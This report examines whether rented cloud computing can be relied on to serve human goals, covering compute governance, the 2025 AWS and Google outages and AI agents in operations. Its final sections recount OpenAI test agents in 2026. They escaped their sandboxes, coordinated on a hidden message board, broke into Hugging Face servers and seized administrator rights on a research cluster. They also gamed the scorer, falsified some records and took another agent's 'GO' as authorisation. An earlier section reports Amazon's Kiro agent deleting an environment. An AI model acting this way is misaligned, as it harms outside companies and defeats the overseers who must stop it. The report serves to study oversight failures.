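# Can computing power in the cloud be relied on to serve human goals?

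## What it means for cloud computing power to serve human goals

Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network from someone else who owns and operates the machines. Computing power, or "compute", refers both to the capacity of processors to carry out calculations and to the hardware that supplies it. Most large-scale computing and nearly all advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now run on machines that belong to a few companies. Software starts and stops these machines, usually at the request of a customer far away. Whether people can rely on this arrangement depends partly on engineering and partly on whose goals the machines serve when the people involved want different things.

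### Data centres, clusters and the two kinds of AI work

The machines are housed in data centres, which are industrial buildings with their own power equipment, cooling, backup generators and security. The smallest unit is the server, roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. Servers fill racks, and fast connections join many racks into a cluster, which its operators manage as one resource. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) uses "data centre" for the building and everything in it, and "cluster" for the linked hardware alone, since one building may hold several clusters. Servers for AI contain AI accelerators, which are processors specialised for AI calculations. The most common kind is the GPU, a chip first designed for drawing images. Google makes its own kind, the TPU.

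People in the industry usually give the size of a data centre in megawatts, because owners seldom publish how fast their hardware calculates. Pilz and Heim put a typical new data centre in 2023 at about 20 megawatts, enough for about 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to the rocket and AI company SpaceX, is much larger, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced an agreement to use all of it.

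This hardware does two kinds of AI work, training and inference. In training, software builds a model from data by repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until its predictions improve. Thousands of accelerators share the task and must keep exchanging results, so one slow chip or connection can hold up the rest. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. Inference still takes up more AI computing than training because so many people use the models every day. The paper cites estimates of inference's share that range from 60% at Google to 90% at Amazon, though these date from 2022 or earlier.

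SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own chatbot, Grok, for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). There are two reported explanations, which may both be true. The first is technical. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the site's mixture of chip types made it unfit for training Grok but left it usable for inference. Constantin also relayed a Bloomberg report of delays and mismatched chips when SpaceX tried to connect the site to its other data centres. The second explanation came from Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and said the company had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2 (Euronews, 2026).

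A few developers build such sites themselves, but cost keeps most from doing so. Pilz and Heim estimated that the building, power and cooling for a 20-megawatt data centre cost $100 million to $200 million, excluding servers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that AI developers so often rent because of this upfront cost and economies of scale. The cost also rose quickly. Sastry and colleagues report that the computation behind notable AI models doubled about every six months after 2010, while the computation that a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Over two years, the computation used grew sixteenfold while the amount a dollar buys at most doubled, so a developer that wanted to keep up had to spend about eight times as much. Because distance slows the exchange of data between chips, the money went into large clusters in one place rather than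 many small ones.

### Renting a machine and renting an answer

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard definition of cloud computing. Two of its criteria bear on control. A customer can obtain machines "without requiring human interaction with each service provider", so normally nobody at the provider reads an order before software carries it out. The provider also meters each customer's use, which records how much computing the customer used but not necessarily what for.

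Mell and Grance distinguish three kinds of service by how much the customer controls. Under infrastructure as a service, the customer rents something close to a bare machine and installs its choice of operating system and programs, while the provider controls the physical hardware and the software that divides it among customers. Under platform as a service, the customer supplies its own programs and the provider manages the operating system. Under software as a service, the customer uses a finished application and controls at most a few settings. A person who types a question into a chatbot is using software as a service.

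The same company can be a customer at one level and a provider at the next. Anthropic rents machines from SpaceX and sells the use of Claude to subscribers, who have no say over which machines it runs on. Heim and colleagues reserve the term "compute provider" for companies that let the user of the hardware decide what to run on it. They also count companies that supply only their own AI teams, because otherwise such a company could avoid any duty placed on providers by not describing itself as its own customer.

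### Whose wishes

Several parties can have a stake in one data centre, including the owner of the machines and the customer who rents them. The customer is often the AI developer who trained the model, as Anthropic is in Memphis, but a hospital may also rent machines to run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. End users put questions to the model. Governments make rules for all of these parties and are sometimes customers themselves. People who neither use the machines nor signed a contract can also be affected, such as an applicant whom a model rejects or a family living next to the power plant.

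Musk claimed in a post on X that his company could take its machines back from Anthropic, its customer, if Anthropic's AI acted in ways that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) pointed out that the press release contained no such clause, and Euronews reported that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract. If the right exists, its effect depends heavily on who decides what counts as harm. The length of the lease may matter more. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* describes a 180-day lease followed by a 90-day notice period, far shorter than a 36-month contract. Such a lease lets the owner take the machines back for its own models after a few months, without any finding of harm.

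Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes the gas turbines that power Colossus 2 from across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and the families who cannot sleep because of the noise. Mississippi had determined that portable turbines could run for up to a year without air permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 over what it called an unpermitted power plant. The US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. The Pentagon had also awarded the AI company a contract worth up to $200 million. Different parts of government therefore acted as permitting authority, party to the dispute and customer, so it would be a mistake to treat "the government" as a single representative of the public.

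AI agents complicate all of these relations. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. Any of the parties may use one: a customer to start and stop machines, a provider to look for faults, or an end user to run an errand. The agent gives orders in somebody's name, using a credential such as a password or key. The cloud's software checks the credential, but not whether the person behind the agent would have wanted the order.

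### Obedience, oversight and accountability

"Serving human goals" is too loose a phrase to check against anything. It becomes more useful as three separate tests:

- **Obedience:** the machines do what an authorised person ordered.
- **Oversight:** someone can see what the machines do and stop it.
- **Accountability:** those who give the orders answer to the people affected.

Obedience concerns the order as given, which may differ from what the person giving it wanted. "Authorised" means entitled by contract or law, so a cloud that serves a thief with a stolen password has failed on obedience. Oversight requires the ability both to watch a job and to halt it. Accountability requires that the people affected, or a court, regulator or elected body acting for them, can demand reasons and impose consequences, so a published apology is not enough.

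Each test can fail while the other two hold, as three invented cases show.

Suppose a county flood office rents cloud computers to forecast river levels. An engineer orders a forecast using this morning's rainfall, but a fault in the scheduling software supplies last week's figures instead. Within minutes, a colleague notices the wrong date on a screen and stops the job. That evening, the head of the office explains the lapse to the elected county council. The computers did not do what the engineer ordered, but the human oversight worked.

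Suppose the elected board of a farmers' cooperative orders a program in the cloud to run the irrigation pumps through a holiday weekend. Nobody has arranged for anyone to watch the pumps or be able to switch them off. Heavy rain arrives on Saturday, the program keeps watering as ordered, and the lower fields flood. On Tuesday the members call a meeting, make the board pay for the lost crop and vote out its chairman. The program obeyed the board, and the members held the board accountable, but they did so three days too late to save the crop.

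In the last case, a lender programs its rented machines to refuse every loan application from certain poor districts. By any engineering measure, this is the best-run system of the three. The machines carry out the instruction without error, and the lender's engineers follow each decision live and could stop the program in seconds. But the applicants get no reason for the refusal and have no right to appeal under that country's law, and no regulator covers the lender.

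As the lender's case illustrates, a perfectly obedient data centre may still serve bad goals. It carries out the aims of whoever gives the orders, good or bad, and makes that person more capable. Sastry and colleagues list surveillance to oppress a population among the extreme risks of AI, and a government that wanted such a system would need its machines to be reliable. Automation may also remove a check, because people can refuse to carry out an order. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a defence contract, after its employees protested. An official who can send orders straight to a cluster doesn't depend on people who might refuse.

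This doesn't mean that machines should refuse orders on their own judgement. Someone also shapes what a machine refuses, whether the provider who wrote the terms of use or the developer who trained the model, and it still matters whom they answer to. For example, Musk claims the right to reclaim Colossus 1. Using that right might stop a real harm one day, but the decision would lie with the owner of a competing AI company.

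### Compute as a point of public control

If owners and customers cannot always be trusted to hold themselves to account, public authorities could act on the hardware. Compute governance is the use of computing resources as a point of public control over AI. Sastry and eighteen colleagues from universities, research institutes and OpenAI argue for it. They observe that the amount of compute is a fair guide to what a general-purpose AI system can do and, once it is in service, to how widely people use it. They add that compute is far easier to control than the other ingredients of AI.

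Even if the law usually deals with harmful uses of a product and leaves its ingredients alone, Sastry and colleagues doubt that rules on use would be enough for AI, though they expect those too. A finished model runs on relatively few chips, thieves can steal it, and its developer can publish it for anyone to copy, so regulators who wait until a model is in use will miss some of the places where it runs. Training the most capable models takes a large cluster, which is harder to miss. They argue that control at the training stage is possible because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated.

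Large computing clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts, and a site that large needs permits, cooling equipment and a large power supply. In Southaven, people can hear the power supply from their beds. Yet Gaffney reports that state regulators counted 69 turbines there by July 2026, more than double the number the company had acknowledged, so even a conspicuous site may not be accurately recorded. Owners could also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, as Sastry and colleagues concede. More seriously, observers can tell little from outside a building about the work done inside it, and most data centres mix AI with other jobs.

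Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. The crudest way is to disconnect the network or the power. Processing time is also finite, so while one customer uses it, another cannot. By contrast, anyone can copy ideas and data at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA method of encryption. Intruders do get into computers, and an operator can expel them only after detecting them. The power to exclude belongs first to whoever possesses the hardware, and a public authority has it only if the law obliges the possessor to act.

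The third property, quantifiability, lets lawmakers write a rule with a number in it. Chips can be counted, and their speed is a published specification. AI computation has a common unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. While it was in force, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and also clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The two thresholds are connected, since total computation is speed multiplied by time:

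10<sup>26</sup> operations ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

A cluster exactly at the reporting limit would need that long to train a reportable model at full rated speed, and longer in practice.

Measuring the hardware is easier than measuring the compute used for a particular model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies do not always track the exact amount, and that a developer could claim to have spread the computation over several models or to have wasted much of it. A threshold that counts only training compute also leaves out inference, through which a model has much of its effect on the world. Compute is also a weak guide to the risks of small specialised models, some of which may be dangerous without coming near a threshold.

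Finally, the supply of advanced AI chips is unusually concentrated. Nvidia dominates their design. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Newcomers would need many years and billions of dollars to enter these businesses, so a government with influence over a few firms can affect who gets advanced chips anywhere in the world.

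Sastry and colleagues conclude from these properties that a public authority could do three things: see who is developing advanced AI, influence who receives the means to do so, and enforce rules against those who break them. Seeing and enforcing correspond closely to the two halves of oversight. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers do much of this work, as banks do when they check customers and keep records under anti-money-laundering rules. The technical feasibility of these measures is less certain than the policy debate suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the main policy instruments that rely on control of hardware and finds that they assume such control is feasible without demonstrating it.

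The case for compute governance is weakest on accountability. An authority that can see and stop large computations has power over everyone who needs them, and nothing in the hardware makes that authority answer to anyone. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power and threats to privacy among the main risks of their own proposal, and recommend exempting small-scale computing and attaching legal safeguards to every control. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a resource that is easy to meter and deny tends to end up under the control of a few, and that sharing it is an exception somebody has to organise. Its example is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which European states pool publicly owned supercomputers and, since a 2024 amendment, offer them to European users for training AI.

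## How an order reaches the machines, and how it goes wrong by accident

An order to a cloud passes through several layers of software and equipment before any processor acts on it. Different people control different layers, and nobody sees all of them at once. Suppose an engineer at a drug company wants to train a model on 1,000 rented accelerators. Servers commonly hold eight accelerators each, so she needs 125 servers. She enters one command, and software handles the remaining steps unless something breaks.

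### From the command to the chip

The provider's software must first identify who placed the order. The drug company has an account, and the engineer has a credential for it, usually a temporary token she receives when she signs in. Programs also have credentials, so they can place orders at night without her.

Software then checks whether this credential permits the order. The company's administrators write the rules for their own staff, for example that the engineer may start machines but not delete stored data. The provider also sets a quota, which limits how much the account may use at one time. At Google, a program named Service Control makes these checks on incoming requests. Google describes the program in an incident report included in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Ventrata, a business that runs on Google's cloud.

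An approved order goes to the control plane, the software that creates, assigns, changes and stops machines. Machines that are already running can continue their existing work without it for a while, but problems begin when they need a new machine, a changed setting or a decision about a credential, according to BTW Media, a technology news site. In May 2025 the control plane slowed down in two of Google's US regions (a region is a group of data centres in one area). Google Cloud reported that a typical order took minutes instead of seconds and the slowest took hours, while running machines were unaffected. If the drug company's training run had been in one of those regions, the engineer might have waited hours for the provider to delete her machines. She could still have logged in to them and ended the program herself.

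The control plane relies on a scheduler to find 125 free servers close enough together to exchange data quickly. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a management program holds a lease on each physical server, a claim it must renew every few minutes. If the lease lapses, the server no longer counts as free and takes no new customers, even if it works perfectly. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, published after an outage in October 2025, describes this arrangement. Customers often run a second scheduler on the machines they rent, to divide the training among them.

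On each server, host software usually sets up a virtual machine, a share of the server that behaves like a separate computer, and keeps customers from reading each other's data. This software runs beneath the customer's operating system, so a provider could in principle use it to read the customer's data, unless confidential computing prevents it. In ordinary operation, providers see billing records and how heavily the hardware is used. Heim and colleagues write that providers cannot verify details such as the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data.

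The accelerators run whatever calculations the program sends them and keep no record of who ordered the work. One network links them to each other, and another connects the cluster to the outside. If only the outside connection fails, the training can continue while the engineer cannot reach it.

All of this needs electricity. Based on Pilz and Heim's figures for a typical data centre, the drug company's 1,000 accelerators would draw about 1.25 megawatts. On the morning of 20 October 2026, an underground cable failed outside a Google data centre in London. The site had a second power line, but staff had disconnected it for repairs. The controller that should have started the emergency generators measured voltage on the far side of the open switch, so it detected a normal supply and sent no start signal. A standby controller used the same logic and sensors. When staff tried to move the site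 to another supply remotely, the controller blocked the switch for the same reason. The batteries could supply power for about five minutes.

Staff switched the site to a standby power line, but the machines had already lost power. Power returned to the halls after about an hour and twenty minutes. The main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026), partly because storage devices that had lost power without warning needed a long recovery before Google could safely restore customers' access.

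Several groups of people control the layers between the engineer and the power supply, and those in charge of one layer know little about the others.

| Layer | Who decides | What they can stop | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and credentials | The customer's administrators and, above them, the provider | All further orders under one credential or account | Whether the right person is using a valid credential |
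| Permission check | The customer for its own staff, the provider for quotas | A single order, before it takes effect | What the order is for |
| Control plane | The provider | The start, change or deletion of any machine | What the programs inside a machine are doing |
| Scheduler | The provider for servers, the customer for its own jobs | A job that is waiting or running | Whether the job's results make sense |
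| Host software | The provider | One customer's machine on one server | Which person at the customer started the work |
| Accelerators | Whoever controls the program that runs on them | One calculation | Who has physical access to the chips |
| Network | The provider between sites, the customer inside its private network | Traffic in and out | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Electricity | Site staff and the power company | Everything in the hall, whoever rents it | Which customers' jobs depend on the supply |

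### Who answers for what

Providers call the division of duties "shared responsibility". The provider is responsible for the buildings, hardware, host software and control plane, and the customer for its credentials, permission rules, data and the programs it runs. The customer's share depends on the type of service. A customer who rents infrastructure must also keep the operating system secure, while a chatbot user is responsible for little more than a password and what they type.

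Under this division, if a former employee of the drug company deletes the training run with a credential that still works, the provider's systems have all worked as designed. The customer made the mistake by failing to revoke the credential.

Administrator credentials matter most because they let their holder change the rules. An administrator can create new credentials, widen permissions, lock out colleagues and delete machines. The drug company's directors are legally in charge of the account, but the control plane accepts a valid credential from anyone, whether the head of research, a thief or a program. AI agents have also obtained administrator rights. In practice, whoever holds administrator credentials controls the machines. The directors can appeal to the provider, which has authority over every customer's administrators and can suspend an account, but an appeal needs people and time,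 and a program can delete a cluster in moments. The provider's own administrators also hold credentials, some of which give access to many customers' machines.

Even the people with the most power over a cloud account depend on the sign-in system. During the October 2025 outage, some holders of the root credential, the most powerful one in an AWS account, got errors when they tried to log in to the management console.

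### Amazon, October 2025: an empty address record

That outage began with two copies of the same program getting in each other's way. Nobody had attacked AWS or typed a wrong command.

The program looked after the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses for many of its own services. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the directory that translates names into numerical addresses. A service of this size has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, too many for people to update by hand. One program, the Planner, therefore writes a new plan at intervals, listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the latest plan into effect, so that the work goes on if one of them fails. Late on 19 October, in Northern Virginia, the following happened:

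1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same moment the delayed Enactor, whose check was by now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one at the region's main address.
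5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and every address in it disappeared.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The deletion left the record for DynamoDB empty and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the error.

From 11:48 pm Pacific time, systems could not connect to DynamoDB at its main address in the region. The failure soon spread to the upper layers of the chain of command. Many customers could not sign in, and the service that issues temporary credentials returned errors. Customers could not open support cases either. AWS had designed the support site to bypass its account system if that system stopped responding, but the system responded incorrectly instead, and the site blocked legitimate customers. A defect also made one AWS data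 service rely on systems in Northern Virginia, so its customers in every region could not use some credentials for about an hour and a half.

AWS's engineers had traced the fault to the address record by 12:38 am, fifty minutes after it began. They needed almost two more hours to restore the record, partly because they first had to get the company's internal tools working.

The DynamoDB database was back by 2:40 am, but customers still could not reliably start new machines. The program that manages physical servers needed the database to renew its leases on them, and while it was down the leases had slowly expired. When the program then tried to renew leases across the whole region, there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, which added new attempts to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies, and from 4:14 am they limited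 incoming work and restarted the program in stages. The leases were in place again by 5:28 am.

Network settings then became backlogged, and new machines started without working connections. Automatic health checks alternately failed and passed them, and other software responded by taking healthy equipment out of service. Engineers switched that automation off at 9:36 am, which brought the equipment back. AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 pm, about fourteen and a half hours after it began with a fault in one record. Correcting that record had taken just over two and a half hours.

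Machines already running before midnight stayed healthy throughout. A training run the drug company had started that afternoon could have continued if it did not rely on DynamoDB or another failed service. If the engineer had ordered it at 3 am, she might have got the message "insufficient capacity", even though the servers were there.

Outside Amazon, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, an article about a later incident, also lists Snapchat, the game Fortnite and the payment service Venmo as affected by the earlier outage.

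### Google, June 2025: a blank field

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 started in the permission check. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to Service Control for extra quota checks. Google releases new code region by region so that a fault appears in one place before it can do harm everywhere. But this code ran only when there was a certain kind of policy to process, and no such policy existed yet, so the release reached every region without the faulty code ever running.

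At about 10:45 am Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered Service Control's database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the change to all regions within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, had no instructions for handling them, and crashed. It restarted, read them again and crashed again. Because Service Control could not check orders, Google's cloud rejected orders from authorized customers. The failure did not directly affect machines and streams that were already running.

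Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code had a "red button", a switch to disable it, but engineers had to prepare the switch and send it out to all regions, which took until about forty minutes after the incident began. Smaller regions then recovered. In Google's large Iowa region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Engineers had to slow the restarts down, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some Google products took longer, and BTW Media reports that the whole incident lasted more than seven hours.

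Google posted no notice for about the first hour because the outage had also taken down its public status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google's cloud and got no warning from that either. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, found that Spotify and Fitbit were among the services affected. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* also lists Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, along with some services from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Ventrata had problems with its web checkout and payment processing.

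Google promised to redesign Service Control so that it "fails open", meaning that requests go through if a check breaks. This is sensible for quotas, since a customer who briefly exceeds a limit does little damage. It would be dangerous for checks on who may give orders, because a broken check would let anyone give them. Google did not specify which checks the change would cover. When a check breaks, a provider has to choose between refusing good orders and accepting bad ones, and the June outage showed that refusing good orders also harms people.

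### Why the staff could not simply override it

Both companies wrote these accounts of their own failures. Outsiders can confirm which services stopped and when, but have to take the internal causes largely on trust. On that evidence, not knowing the cause was a small part of the problem. Google's engineers knew it within ten minutes and AWS's within fifty. By then the damage was done, because software can spread an error in seconds, before a person has time to object. People therefore have to oversee such a system before an error occurs, by testing changes and limiting how fast they spread. Google drew the same conclusion, and now wants worldwide data to spread in steps, with time to detect a fault, even where the business would prefer it to be instant.

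Repair was slow because it depended on the systems that had failed. AWS had to fix internal tools first, and Google's status page depended on the cloud whose status it reported. In London the staff sent their override through the controller that had caused the trouble. AWS had already tried the obvious remedy, which is to make repair tools independent of what they repair. It had designed the Enactor, the program that failed, with as few dependencies as possible so that it could help recovery "in any scenario".

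Spare copies did not help much either, because they protect against a broken part but not against a mistake that all the copies share. London's standby controller made the same error as the active one. At AWS, the duplication even made the fault possible, because the fault arose when two Enactors collided.

Turning automation off or slowing it down worked several times. After its outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could correct them, and Google froze changes to Service Control. Neither company could manage without such software for long, given the number of records and requests involved.

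### AI agents as operators

The programs that failed in 2025 followed fixed rules. Google has since described how it lets AI agents, whose behaviour is harder to predict, work on its live systems. *AI in SRE*, by Malesevic and Heiser, reports that these agents investigate incidents and "in some cases" take steps to limit the damage on their own, but gives no figure for how often they do so. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running.) Google is keeping the conventional automation that already works. The paper gives as one reason for the change that AI also helps developers produce far more code, which creates more chances for something to break.

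A longer white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, sets out five levels of autonomy:

- **Level 0:** people do everything, from the investigation to the repair.
- **Level 1:** the AI investigates and makes suggestions, and a person decides and acts.
- **Level 2:** the AI can also act, once a person has approved the plan.
- **Level 3:** the AI acts without approval, but only in specific, well-defined situations.
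- **Level 4:** the AI handles a whole incident, including unfamiliar ones, and changes its approach if the first attempt fails.

The step from level 2 to level 3 removes the person who could say no in time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want technical limits to do that job. They would give each agent its own identity and grant it permissions only when it needs them, because a single bad instruction could bring down Google's services worldwide if the agent used the standing credentials of the developer who built it. The agent or a reviewer must be able to simulate a change before it takes effect. To take a group of machines out of service, an agent must send the request through a separate program that checks whether enough capacity would remain. Human requests go through the same check. Such a limit might have helped in 2025, since it applies whether the mistake comes from an AI, a person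 or a conventional script.

An incident at AWS in December 2025 shows why the credentials matter. The Financial Times, as relayed by the AI news site The Decoder, reported a 13-hour interruption, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also told the newspaper about a second incident involving another Amazon tool. Amazon disputes the newspaper's account. It blamed the December interruption on user error and misconfigured access controls, and said it affected a single cost-reporting service in one region. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected".

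The two explanations are compatible. An agent can only delete what its credential allows, so Amazon is right that the permissions were at fault and that a person or any other tool could have done the same damage with them. But that doesn't settle whether an engineer with those permissions would have chosen to delete the system. AWS later required a second person's review for access to live systems, which, as The Decoder observed, is an odd remedy if the whole problem was one user's mistake.

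Other companies are moving in the same direction, with more hesitation. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) cites a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals about the use of AI in running networks. In the survey, 28.5% reported that AI took autonomous actions, compared with about 20% in earlier rounds, and 60% had AI recommend steps that a person then started. Trust, or the time needed to build it, was the biggest barrier to autonomous action for 59.7%. The respondents were mostly users of technology rather than cloud providers, so the figures are little evidence of how AWS or Microsoft run their own data centres.

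There are good reasons for the hesitation. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, writes in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that in his experience AI is extremely good at reading system logs but still tends to mistake correlation for cause when it looks for the origin of a fault. That weakness would have mattered in Northern Virginia, where one empty record caused dozens of services to fail together.

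Another difficulty is keeping the remaining engineers able to fix faults by hand. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that engineers should design safety limits for AI instead of fixing faults directly, and that it is counterproductive to try to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the scale of the systems. But engineers had to work out how to revive AWS's lease managers, because there was no established procedure. Malesevic and Heiser do ask for an automated or manual backup in case the AI fails, but a manual backup needs people who are in practice. Google has chosen to preserve manual skills at its London data centre, where staff now have written steps for starting the generators and switching the power supply by hand before the batteries run out, and rehearse them twice in every shift.

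## AI agents that used computing power nobody had given them

The coding agent in Amazon's disputed incident of December 2025 used permissions an engineer already had. Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI gained permissions nobody had meant them to have. They built a message board, broke into another company's servers and became administrators of one of OpenAI's own clusters. Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026.

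### What OpenAI was testing

Most of the agents in the July events were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model, to learn how much damage the model could do and which safeguards it needs. During these tests, OpenAI switches off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because a refusal would reveal little about the model's ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without a direct connection to the internet, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

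Two models took part in the attack on the other company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and never planned to release. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution, but the agents rarely gave up on them.

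The sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a store of approved software that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Many agents shared one credential for it. Artifactory itself had internet access so that it could fetch new software.

### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began outside the hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open. While looking for a way around the block, it left a file in Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent lacked a file of protein data and left a note there asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential let them write there, so they didn't have to break into anything.

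By 26 May agents had also reached the internet through Artifactory. A team inside OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the message board or see its significance. In late June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

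On 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. Responders found a user account that agents had created, took the service offline and rebuilt it. The rebuild also wiped the message board. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays one possible reason why nobody connected these events. According to Reuters, OpenAI tested its models on a separate system that it did not monitor by default, and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many simultaneous tests.

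### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a new message board. The best figures for what followed come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 had used the board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

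OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

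Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. A customer of the cloud provider Modal had left an application open without a login, and the agents took it over and used the customer's machine as a base for the attack. Modal said its own platform and the isolation between customers had held. Another company's agents were therefore able to use Modal's machines even though Modal had done its part under shared responsibility.

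Some agents gave orders to others. METR estimates that a single coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent paused because it had identified Hugging Face in its reasoning text as outside the task. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised anything. Some agents declined to join the attack and called it unethical in their reasoning.

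METR's numbers are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they assessed contained entries that agents had falsified, though on a small scale. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text.

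Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without naming OpenAI, and had called in the FBI before the two companies linked the attack to OpenAI.

### 19 July: administrators of a research cluster

A separate episode followed inside OpenAI. METR did not investigate it, and the details come only from OpenAI. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who studied both reports, considers it the more worrying of the two episodes. He describes it in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) as agents taking over part of OpenAI itself.

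On 19 July, agents in the tests gained full administrator rights over a research cluster. Some of them ran on a different internal model from the one behind the Hugging Face attack, and regained control of Artifactory with material that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI's log gives the following times, in UTC:

- **12:03:** a monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual use of credentials linked to Artifactory.
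- **14:43:** agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some that belong to the monitoring tool.
- **15:59:** agents gain full control of one of the cluster's machines.
- **16:35:** agents start a pod, a small package of running software, with far-reaching rights over the cluster.
- **17:34:** one agent captures the flag it had originally set out to get.
- **17:37:** staff begin to stop the ExploitGym runs.

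The agents thus made their largest gains after the alarm was raised, and that delay matters for any plan to shut such a system down. They also changed the network by creating public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to machines inside. The control plane accepted the change because the credentials were valid. According to OpenAI, this potentially exposed a limited part of its research infrastructure, though the company does not report that any outsider came in that way.

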